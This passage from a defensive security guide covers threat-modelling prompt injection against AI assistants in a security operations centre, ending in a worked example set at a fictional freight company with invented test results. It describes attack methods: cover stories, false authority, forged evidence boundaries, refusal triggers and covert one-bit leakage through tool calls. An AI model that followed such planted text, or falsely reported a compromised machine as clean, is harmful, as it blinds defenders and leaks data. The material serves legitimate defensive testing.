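Read-only access is the easiest of these to justify. An agent that can only search logs can't unlock an account, whatever it reads. If the agent needs to change something, software outside the model can check each request. *LogJack* suggests allowing reads, requiring approval for changes, and blocking shell commands and changes to permissions.

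David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine their text, so failed tool calls may also reveal an attack early. If a summariser with no right to isolate computers tries to isolate one, the SOC should treat the blocked request as an alert.

Detection is independent if the SOC can learn of an intrusion from something the attacker's text can't influence, such as an alert from another system. Two tools that quote the same planted string aren't independent.

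Even with these controls, a read-only agent can report that an infected computer is clean, and data can escape through permitted actions. Microsoft describes a covert channel in which an agent leaks one bit of information by calling or not calling a tool, if the attacker can observe which it did.

### Six design patterns

A team can also arrange the models so that the one reading hostile text cannot take actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. The guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

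| Pattern | How it works | Possible use in a SOC | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Turning an analyst's question into a saved search | Very little, but the model can't analyse the evidence |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any evidence | A standard first check of an alert | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of a report |
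| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each item and returns a restricted answer, which another step combines | Sorting reported emails one at a time | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own item |
| Dual model | A model with tools plans the work, and a model without tools reads the evidence | An investigation with response tools | Make the reader's answers wrong |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and isolated models | A longer investigation with known steps | Change the data that the program handles |
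| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Questions into which an analyst has pasted hostile text | Influence the first step, before the software removes the text |

In the dual model pattern, the planner has to use answers that it never reads. For example, an agent might have to find a suspicious domain in an email and look it up.

1. The planning model asks the reading model to extract the domain.
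2. Ordinary software stores the answer under a label, such as "domain 1", and gives the planner only the label.
3. The planner requests a lookup of "domain 1".
4. The software inserts the real value when it runs the lookup.

Hostile text in the email never enters the planner's prompt, so it can't add a tool call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design formally and shows two remaining problems. The model that reads the email can return a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. It can also copy private notes into a reply that the plan sends outside.

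Tags that record where each value came from can stop that leak, because a monitor checks them before anything leaves. A plan can still leak information through its choices. If the reader's answer depends on a secret and the plan takes a different visible action for each answer, an observer learns part of the secret. The monitor therefore has to track what influenced a choice as well as what data a message contains.

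The patterns also make the system somewhat less useful. An investigator often decides the next step from the last result, which a fixed plan doesn't allow. Map-reduce stops one malicious record from affecting how the model reads another, but it separates evidence that belongs together. An attack may be visible only across a thousand failed logins, each of which looks harmless alone. Ordinary software can count the logins before any model reads them, though that works only for attack patterns the team expected.

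A manipulated verdict is a more serious problem for a SOC than for most other users of these patterns. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that collects invoices, where the worst a malicious file can do is get itself marked as an invoice. That does little harm to an accounts department, but in malware triage, getting one file marked as harmless may be all the attacker wanted. None of the paper's ten case studies covers a SOC. The patterns protect the tools well, but a team that relies on the model's verdict still needs another way to check it.

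### Why did fixed formats work in two studies and fail in a third?

A fixed output format seems to protect the verdict, but the evidence conflicts. It nearly stopped the attacks in Nakajima's tests of a forensic agent, but a third of the false-authority attacks on labels still worked despite it in Pandey and Bhujang's log tests.

A third study, *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), applied the format to what the agent reads and had results closer to Nakajima's. Before each tool call, the model specifies the expected data and its form, such as a date or an email address. A model then extracts only that data from the result. A second check gives tool results to a model and treats them as suspicious if they trigger another tool call. Together, these kept the average attack success rate below 1% with three open models.

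| Study | What the format restricted | What counted as success | Did the format allow the answer the attacker requested? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakajima | The agent's final report | The agent hid the threat | Not in the requested words | 0% to 12% |
| Yu and colleagues | The data that reached the agent | The agent carried out a planted action | Usually not | Below 1%, with the second check |
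| Pandey and Bhujang | The label | The model called an attack benign | Yes | 33% for false authority |

The fourth column probably explains much of the difference. Nakajima planted an instruction to write a particular sentence announcing a clean scan, but a report with set fields had no obvious place for it. Yu and colleagues' attacks used instructions to take actions, which don't look like dates. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker wanted the model to answer "benign", which was one of the permitted answers.

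Other differences include the sample report in Nakajima's strict request and the small, older model that Pandey and Bhujang used. No study changed only the format, so the share due to each cause is unknown.

The result below 1% also needs care because Yu and colleagues used three fixed attacks, all of them commands. Their second check resembles MELON, a defence that runs the model again and compares its tool calls. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without knowledge of how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge. An attacker using a cover story might not need to adapt it, because it triggers no tool call and long passages such as emails can't be reduced to a date or an address.

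A SOC should use fixed formats, because they prevent stray links and invented commands. It should test them with hostile text written to elicit an answer the format permits. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend making the model cite the fields that support a benign verdict. Software can then check who controls those fields and reject the verdict if all of them contain text the attacker wrote.

### When human review fails

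Human approval is the last control in this order because it works only if the reviewer can spot the mistake. Nakajima suggests checking whether an agent's response has the right format, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the expected scope. These checks are reasonable for a hijacked action, but a false report that a computer is clean would pass all three because only its conclusion is wrong.

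A reviewer can't check the model's verdict from its summary alone and needs the original records, including any that the software left out of the prompt. Even a careful reviewer can miss something that the screen doesn't show. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of private data hidden in a draft email as non-printing characters.

They also warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. Having a person check every alert would also take roughly as much work as the analyser was supposed to save. If a SOC had 3,000 alerts a day and a person spent two minutes on each, the review would take 100 hours, or more than 12 eight-hour shifts.

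Reviewing a random sample of closed alerts takes less work than reviewing them all, but it is more useful for measuring how well the analyser works than for catching a particular intrusion. Suppose the analyser closes 2,000 alerts a day, 20 of them wrongly, and an analyst checks 50 at random each day. Over five days, the analyst has about a 92% chance of finding at least one mistake. But an intrusion that raised only one alert has a 2.5% chance of being in that day's sample. The team should therefore check every proposed closure of the most serious alerts and sample the others.

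More cautious models can increase the reviewers' work too. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* describes a test in which GPT-5-mini was the best of the models at detecting malicious activity but called every harmless case "uncertain". In a working SOC, a person would have had to review each of those cases. The test covered one attack scenario, so the result may not apply elsewhere, but a team should measure how many harmless cases its analyser can close.

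Waiting for approval also gives an intruder who is already inside more time. A person can review easily reversible actions afterwards, but closing a serious alert needs approval first.

### Matching each goal with a control

The table is a starting point for matching controls to the six attack goals. The second column lists controls that depend on the model, and the third lists controls that still work if the hostile text manipulates the model.

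| Attack goal | Make success less likely | Limit the damage | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an attack | Mark untrusted fields; tell the model to look for evidence against any innocent explanation | Keep serious alerts open until a person has read the original records; link alerts from separate systems | The attacker wrote all the available evidence, or the person believes the same story |
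| Misdirect the investigation | Require a citation for every finding | Have software copy names and addresses from parsed fields and count repeated evidence once | Accurate records point to an innocent party whose network the attacker used |
| Deny analysis | Choose a model with a low refusal rate on security material | Record unfinished analyses separately and send them for another kind of check | The attacker creates more unfinished cases than people can handle |
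| Trigger a harmful action | Tell the agent to report and not to carry out fixes | Remove the tool, or restrict its targets and require approval | The agent takes a permitted action against the wrong permitted target |
| Leak confidential data | Tell the model not to put private data in links | Keep private data out of the prompt; block images and unapproved destinations | Small amounts escape through permitted actions |
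| Plant false information | Tell the model to label unconfirmed claims | Save the source with each note and require separate evidence before reuse | Two sources that seem separate both repeat the attacker's claim |

The team should record the remaining risk in the register and have a named person accept it. David C says that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. If the team can't accept the risk in the first row, it can still use the analyser to rank alerts but not to close them, provided that analysts eventually read the lowest-ranked ones.

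## What does a complete threat model look like for one small system?

This example uses a fictional freight company with 800 employees and five security analysts. Its system, test results and decision are also fictional, but the example draws on real studies. Each day, employees report about 100 suspicious emails, and sensors on their laptops raise about 60 alerts. The company wants an assistant that labels and summarises both, looks up addresses, closes tickets and isolates laptops.

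The SOC lead, an email engineer and an endpoint engineer write the threat model. For a system this small, they begin with what the company most wants to protect and set three limits:

- Evidence of an intrusion stays in the queue until a person has read it.
- The assistant never disconnects a server.
- Nothing from a ticket leaves the company except an address that needs a lookup.

### The diagram and the inventory

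The data-flow diagram has six steps:

1. An outsider emails an employee, who clicks a "report phishing" button and may add a note. The mail gateway sends the original email to the ticketing system.
2. Sensors on the laptops send alerts to the SIEM, which opens a ticket for each one.
3. A program called the prompt builder takes a ticket, cuts long text, adds up to three similar closed tickets and joins everything to the standing instructions.
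4. The model may request a lookup. A program asks an outside service about the address and adds the reply to the prompt.
5. The model returns a label, a summary and sometimes an action. A separate action program checks the action and carries it out.
6. Closed tickets go into the library that the prompt builder searches.

The team draws trust boundaries at the mail gateway, between the laptops and the SIEM, around the prompt, at the lookup service and in front of the action program. It adds another between the library and the prompt because closed tickets quote attackers' emails, even though the library's data never leaves the SOC.

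The team then traces each field back to its author and fills in the inventory.

| Field | Who records it | Who controls its contents | Access needed | What survives | Changes on the way | Model task | Where the output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | Mail gateway | Sender, as free text | None | First 20,000 characters, including hidden text | HTML becomes plain text | Label, summary | Ticket, library |
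| Sender's name and subject | Mail gateway | Sender, as free text | None | 300 characters | Gateway decodes them | Label | Ticket |
| Employee's note | Report button | Employee, as free text | A staff account | 500 characters | None | Label, summary | Ticket, library |
| File name in an alert | Laptop sensor | Whoever named the file | None, if an employee opens an attachment | 255 characters | None | Label, isolation | Ticket, action program |
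| Command line | Laptop sensor | Whoever ran the command | Control of a laptop | 4,000 characters in each of ten records | Sensor decodes base64 | Label, summary, isolation | Ticket, library, action program |
| Device ID | Laptop sensor | Fixed by the recorder | Not open to attackers | 36 characters | None | Isolation | Action program |
| Domain registration details | Lookup service | Domain's owner, partly as free text | The price of a domain | 1,000 characters | Service translates them into English | Label | Ticket |
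| Earlier tickets | Ticketing system | Anyone whose words a ticket quotes | None | 2,000 characters from each of three | Model has summarised them | Label, summary | Ticket, library |

The team corrected one row after testing with marker strings. It had assumed that only an intruder could write to the file name in an endpoint alert. It then emailed a test account an attachment with a marker in its name and opened the attachment on a test laptop. The sensor raised an alert and the marker appeared in the prompt, so a stranger can write to that field without breaking in first.

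### The register

The team sorts its ten threats by the damage each could do before an independent safeguard stopped it.

| Threat | Channel | Goal | Impact | Control | Test | Owner | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An intruder describes data theft as an approved backup | Command line | Hide an attack | An intrusion continues for weeks | Only analysts close endpoint alerts | Cover stories in alerts the assistant normally catches | SOC lead | The analyst believes the story too |
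| 2. A phishing email poses as the company's own training exercise | Email body | Hide an attack | Other recipients give away passwords | Software checks the calendar of exercises | Cover stories in phishing the assistant normally catches | Email engineer | No record contradicts the story |
| 3. A fake end to the evidence introduces a finished verdict | Email body, file name, registration details | Hide an attack | Phishing or an intrusion goes unread | Random markers around evidence; only the domain's age, country and registrar enter the prompt | Forged structure in each channel | Email engineer | The model sometimes accepts the forgery |
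| 4. The model misjudges an ordinary attack | All | None; this is an accident | An attack goes unread | An analyst checks 50 closed tickets a week | Past attacks with no hostile text | SOC lead | The sample misses rare kinds of attack |
| 5. A closed ticket repeats a claim that an attacker's domain belongs to a partner | Earlier tickets | Plant false information | Later attacks look safe | Only tickets that an analyst has confirmed enter the library | Pairs of linked tickets | Ticketing administrator | The analyst confirmed a false claim |
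| 6. An email gets the model to put private text into a lookup | Email body | Leak confidential data | Customer data leaves the company | Software copies addresses from the evidence, and the model picks one | A unique string in each ticket, and a search of outgoing lookups | Network engineer | The lookup reveals that somebody is investigating |
| 7. One attachment sets off genuine alerts across a department | Email attachment | Trigger a harmful action | A department stops work | Two isolations an hour, after which an analyst decides | Twenty alerts at once | Endpoint engineer | A real outbreak has to wait for the analyst |
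| 8. Text in an alert says that an analyst has authorised isolation | File name, command line | Trigger a harmful action | One employee loses up to an hour | The sensor must rate the alert severe, and software takes the device ID from it | Harmless alerts with hostile text | Endpoint engineer | A severe alert is itself a false alarm |
| 9. Padding pushes a phishing link past the length limit | Email body | Deny analysis | The model never receives the link | Software extracts every link before cutting; partial reads cannot close a ticket | Overlong emails | Email engineer | The cut text held other evidence |
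| 10. Text causes the model to refuse | Email body, command line | Deny analysis | Analysts lose time | A refused ticket keeps its priority and goes to a person | Refusal triggers in both channels | SOC lead | Refusals outnumber the analysts' free hours |

The seventh threat involves no hostile text. Every alert is genuine, and the assistant does what its designers intended, but the attacker still gets it to disconnect the department. The limit of two isolations an hour prevents this, but if ransomware reached 40 laptops, the assistant would isolate only two before somebody had to step in. The team accepts this because the analyst on call can lift the limit.

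### The test plan

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends fixing the criteria for deployment before making the decision, so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The team therefore starts by writing its rule, which lets a function run without approval only if software outside the model would catch a wrong decision or the company can undo it within an hour. No more than 10% of harmless cases may cause false alarms.

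The team starts with real attacks from its own records and keeps those that the assistant escalates correctly without hostile text. It counts the rest as ordinary mistakes under the fourth threat. It then adds hostile text to copies of the attacks it kept and runs the copies alongside the originals. Choi and colleagues ran their defended and undefended tests at the same time on the same model version, so an unannounced update could not explain the difference in results.

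| Channel | Clean attacks | Hostile versions | Harmless controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported emails | 50 phishing emails | 300, using six means in each email | 200 newsletters, invoices and training exercises |
| Endpoint alerts | 40 malicious alerts | 240, using six means in each alert | 150 backups, administrators' scripts and security tools |
| Registration details | 20 phishing domains | 60, using three means for each domain | 40 ordinary domains |
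| Earlier tickets | 20 pairs of linked attacks | 20, with a false claim in the first ticket | 20 pairs of harmless tickets |
| Isolation | None | 300 harmless alerts, using 30 texts in ten alerts each | The same 300 alerts without the text |

The six means are a direct command, false authority, forged structure, a cover story, a refusal trigger, and flooding or truncation. The idea for the isolation test comes from *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether an agent avoids running network tools when the only authorisation is in untrusted text. The team switches off the action program's checks for this test so that it measures only the model.

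The cover stories have to fit the evidence. When Choi and colleagues tried three types of story on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a claim of authorised security testing changed 18 of 35 malicious verdicts to benign, while a story that explained each suspicious function changed 29. A team that tested only the first type would have underestimated the risk. A vaguer story, which called the file an academic sample, produced fewer benign verdicts than the security-testing story but lowered more verdicts overall (24 compared with 21). The team therefore counts every lowered verdict, including those that did not become benign.

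Because answers vary, the team runs each case three times and records the worst result. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single runs of Llama 3.1 8B with the majority result of 20 runs and found that a single run gave the wrong classification for about 7.5% of prompts. With three runs, this fell to about 5%. The study measured refusals by a small model, so the assistant's figures may differ. Three runs of one email count as one case.

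All the tests use the real pipeline, from the report button to the action program, and record the final actions without carrying them out. Simulating the model would take fewer resources, but the success rates that Pandey and Bhujang's simulated analyst predicted correlated only weakly with the real model's, at 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for recommendations.

Testing the right model is not enough if the product sometimes uses another one. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes a coding test in which a filter for cybersecurity content sent most requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which produced 95% of the valid responses. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.77% of the time, while none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A SOC's material is likely to trigger such filters, so the team logs which model answers each case.

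The plan also includes a positive control, a system known to have the weakness. The team runs the same hostile texts against a copy of the assistant with its markers and warnings removed. If the texts fail there too, their failure against the finished assistant is only weak evidence that its defences work.

Kaur illustrates why this matters with a set of attacks that succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against a safe one. An attack is then nine times as likely to fail against the safe system (90% versus 10%), so a single failed attack is strong evidence that a system is safe. If the attacks instead succeeded 85% of the time against the safe system, they would be only 1.5 times as likely to fail against it (15% versus 10%).

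### The results

The invented results for the two main channels are below. "Lowered" means that the ticket stayed open with a lower priority.

| Result | Hostile emails | Hostile endpoint alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated as before | 267 | 205 |
| Lowered | 14 | 18 |
| Called harmless | 6 | 9 |
| Refused | 8 | 5 |
| Read only in part | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 300 | 240 |

The assistant called six hostile emails harmless, only 2% of the total. All six were among the 50 emails with cover stories, where the error rate was 12%. Eight of its nine failures on endpoint alerts also involved cover stories, so it failed on 20% of the 40 alerts that carried one.

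The company sends every refused or partly read ticket to an analyst. If the software had treated them as clean, the number of hostile emails that got through would have risen from 6 to 19.

The assistant wrongly escalated 12 of the 200 harmless emails (6%) and 15 of the 150 harmless alerts (10%), so it just met the limit on false alarms. The other channels produced no failures. The model did not recommend isolation for any of the 300 hostile versions of harmless alerts.

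### What 300 clean trials show

If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and it would be lower at any higher failure rate. The 95% upper bound is therefore 1%. For *n* trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

The bound is the highest rate that fits the results reasonably well, and the true rate could be much lower. But the team can't rule out 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the failure rate would have to be at most about 0.05%. Showing that the rate is that low would take around 5,800 trials with no failures, far more than a five-person SOC can prepare.

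The 300 trials also provide less information than 300 independent trials would, because the team wrote only 30 texts and used each one ten times. If the model resists a text in one alert, it will probably resist it in the next. Kaur adjusts for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The 300 trials are then equivalent to about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 1.9%.

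Kaur calls this adjustment approximate. The correlation used here is also a guess, because a test with no failures can't show whether failures come in groups. Writing more texts is more useful than pasting the same ones into more alerts.

### Why real attackers do not follow the formula

The 63% figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't, partly because some cases are much easier than others. In one of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios against Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, and 2.68% of the attempts succeeded. If each attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the attacker should have broken nearly all 40 scenarios at least once, but it broke 27.

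*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows the same effect on an older model from October 2024. Repeating attacks on five tasks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, each with a 57% chance of success, they would almost certainly have succeeded at least once on every task.

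An attacker may therefore gain little by repeating an attempt on a difficult case. But once a text works, the attacker can reuse it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 8,648 of 272,000 attempts succeeded, and found attack strategies that carried over to other tasks and models. A cover story that gets one phishing email past the freight company's assistant could well work for the next hundred emails.

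How much progress an attacker loses after a failed attempt also matters. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) models a task as a series of steps that an AI agent must complete in order. The paper is about an agent's own dangerous abilities, but the mathematics also applies to an intruder. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 1% chance of success per try, and the attacker has 100 tries in total. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the chance of completing both steps is about 1%. If the attacker keeps the first success while working on the second step, the chance is about 26%.

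The claims a clean test can support therefore depend on how much progress a failure erases. In one of their examples, a test records ten failed attempts at each of four steps. That is enough to show that the risk of completing all four is at most 1% over 169 attempts if failures erase all progress, but over only 10 attempts if they erase none. These figures assume that success is never more likely in deployment than in the test, which the test can't establish.

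An attacker loses almost nothing when a phishing email to the freight company fails, but a failed command on a laptop may lead an analyst to disconnect the laptop. Responding quickly to failed attacks therefore reduces the risk even if each attempt against the assistant is as likely to succeed as before.

Other tests support Nasr and colleagues' finding that adaptive attacks succeed far more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports the success rate of the most effective attack on each of several defences, using a small open model. The average across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. CAISI's team raised its success rate from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks for the model it was testing.

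The largest jump is in Anthropic's report, where a version of the automated attacker with longer and more varied training raised the success rate against Opus 5 from 2.68% to 90.93% on the same 40 scenarios. Adding a detector cut that to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario in its 200 attempts. Anthropic considers this test easier for the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios and could retry freely.

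The company therefore adds an adaptive exercise. For two days, a tester uses a language model to attack a private copy of the assistant and sees each verdict. With up to 20 tries at each target, the tester gets the assistant to call four of ten malicious alerts and three of ten phishing emails harmless. By Kaur's reasoning, the whole exercise counts as one trial, because the tester used what they learned from each attempt in the next. It shows that the attack is possible but gives a poor estimate of how often it would work.

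### The release decision

| Function | Decision | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise and rank tickets | Approve | The original evidence appears beside the summary, and analysts read even the lowest-ranked tickets within a day |
| Look up addresses | Approve | Software copies the address from the evidence and sends nothing else |
| Close email tickets | Restrict | Software has matched the email to the training calendar or verified that it came from an approved newsletter, and the analysis is complete |
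| Isolate a laptop | Restrict | The sensor rates the alert severe, the device is a staff laptop, and an analyst reviews the isolation within 15 minutes |
| Close endpoint alerts | Refuse | None |

Ranking is safe enough because a bad label only delays an analyst. Lookups are safer because ordinary code controls what leaves the company. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) supports this kind of control. In its tests, an adaptive attacker eventually broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when application code checked the output. Those attacks aimed to extract secrets, which code can search for, but it can't search for a false verdict in the same way.

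That difference explains the rule for emails. The model may suggest that an email is a training exercise, but the calendar determines whether it is one. This lets the assistant clear many harmless reports without relying on an email's description of itself.

Isolating a laptop is more disruptive than closing an alert, but it is less risky because the employee who loses the connection will call the help desk, and an analyst can restore it in minutes. The test allowed a failure rate of about 2%, which the company can accept because the action program also requires a severe alert and limits isolations to two an hour.

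Wrongly closing an endpoint alert fails both parts of the team's rule. Nobody would call to report the mistake, and the company might not undo it until the intruder had stolen its data. The intruder may also have written most of the evidence in the alert. Cover stories worked in 20% of the fixed tests and also succeeded in the adaptive exercise, so the team has no reason to expect the assistant to catch them all.

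Even a much better test result would not have ruled out a successful injection. Willison (2026) discusses an assistant that had resisted 6,000 injection attempts, but still advises against using an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

Without automatic closure, analysts will spend five hours a day, at five minutes an alert, on work that the company had hoped to automate. The SOC lead proposes connecting the backup schedule to the ticketing system so that software can check the most common innocent explanation. If that works, the company could consider automatically closing only the alerts caused by scheduled backups.

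The head of IT accepts the remaining risks for six months, in writing. During the first two weeks, the assistant only recommends closures and isolations, and analysts carry them out. Microsoft suggests preparing automatic responses, such as disabling a feature, before an incident. The action program therefore suspends both closures and isolations if refusals exceed 10% of a day's tickets or if an analyst finds a closed ticket that contained a real attack.

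### What reopens the threat model

Microsoft describes threat modelling for AI as ongoing work, not a one-time checklist. The team therefore lists the changes that trigger a review and the work each change requires.

| Change | What the team does again |
|---|---|
| A new model version, including a new fallback model | The full set of clean, hostile and harmless cases |
| A new data source, or a change to the parser or prompt builder | Marker strings, the affected inventory rows and the tests for those channels |
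| A new tool | The tool inventory, the three limits and a check of what the tool allows in combination with the others |
| A wider permission, such as isolating servers | The release decision for that function, as if it were new |
| A newly reported technique | New test cases for every channel that could carry it |
| An attack that got past the assistant | The register row it belongs to, or a new row, and the related controls |

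A model upgrade needs a full review even if the vendor says the new version is safer. In Anthropic's first coding test, 9.26% of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5. The difference was mainly due to the fallback to the older model. The freight company's contract requires its vendor to announce model changes. As a check, the team runs 20 fixed cases every morning and investigates if the results shift.

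A new technique deserves attention even if researchers demonstrated it on a different kind of system. The attacks CAISI developed in a simulated workplace also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging tasks. The team gives one analyst two hours a month to read new reports and add cases to the test set. If no other trigger occurs within six months, the head of IT's approval expires, and the assistant loses its permission to close tickets and isolate laptops until the team repeats the tests.
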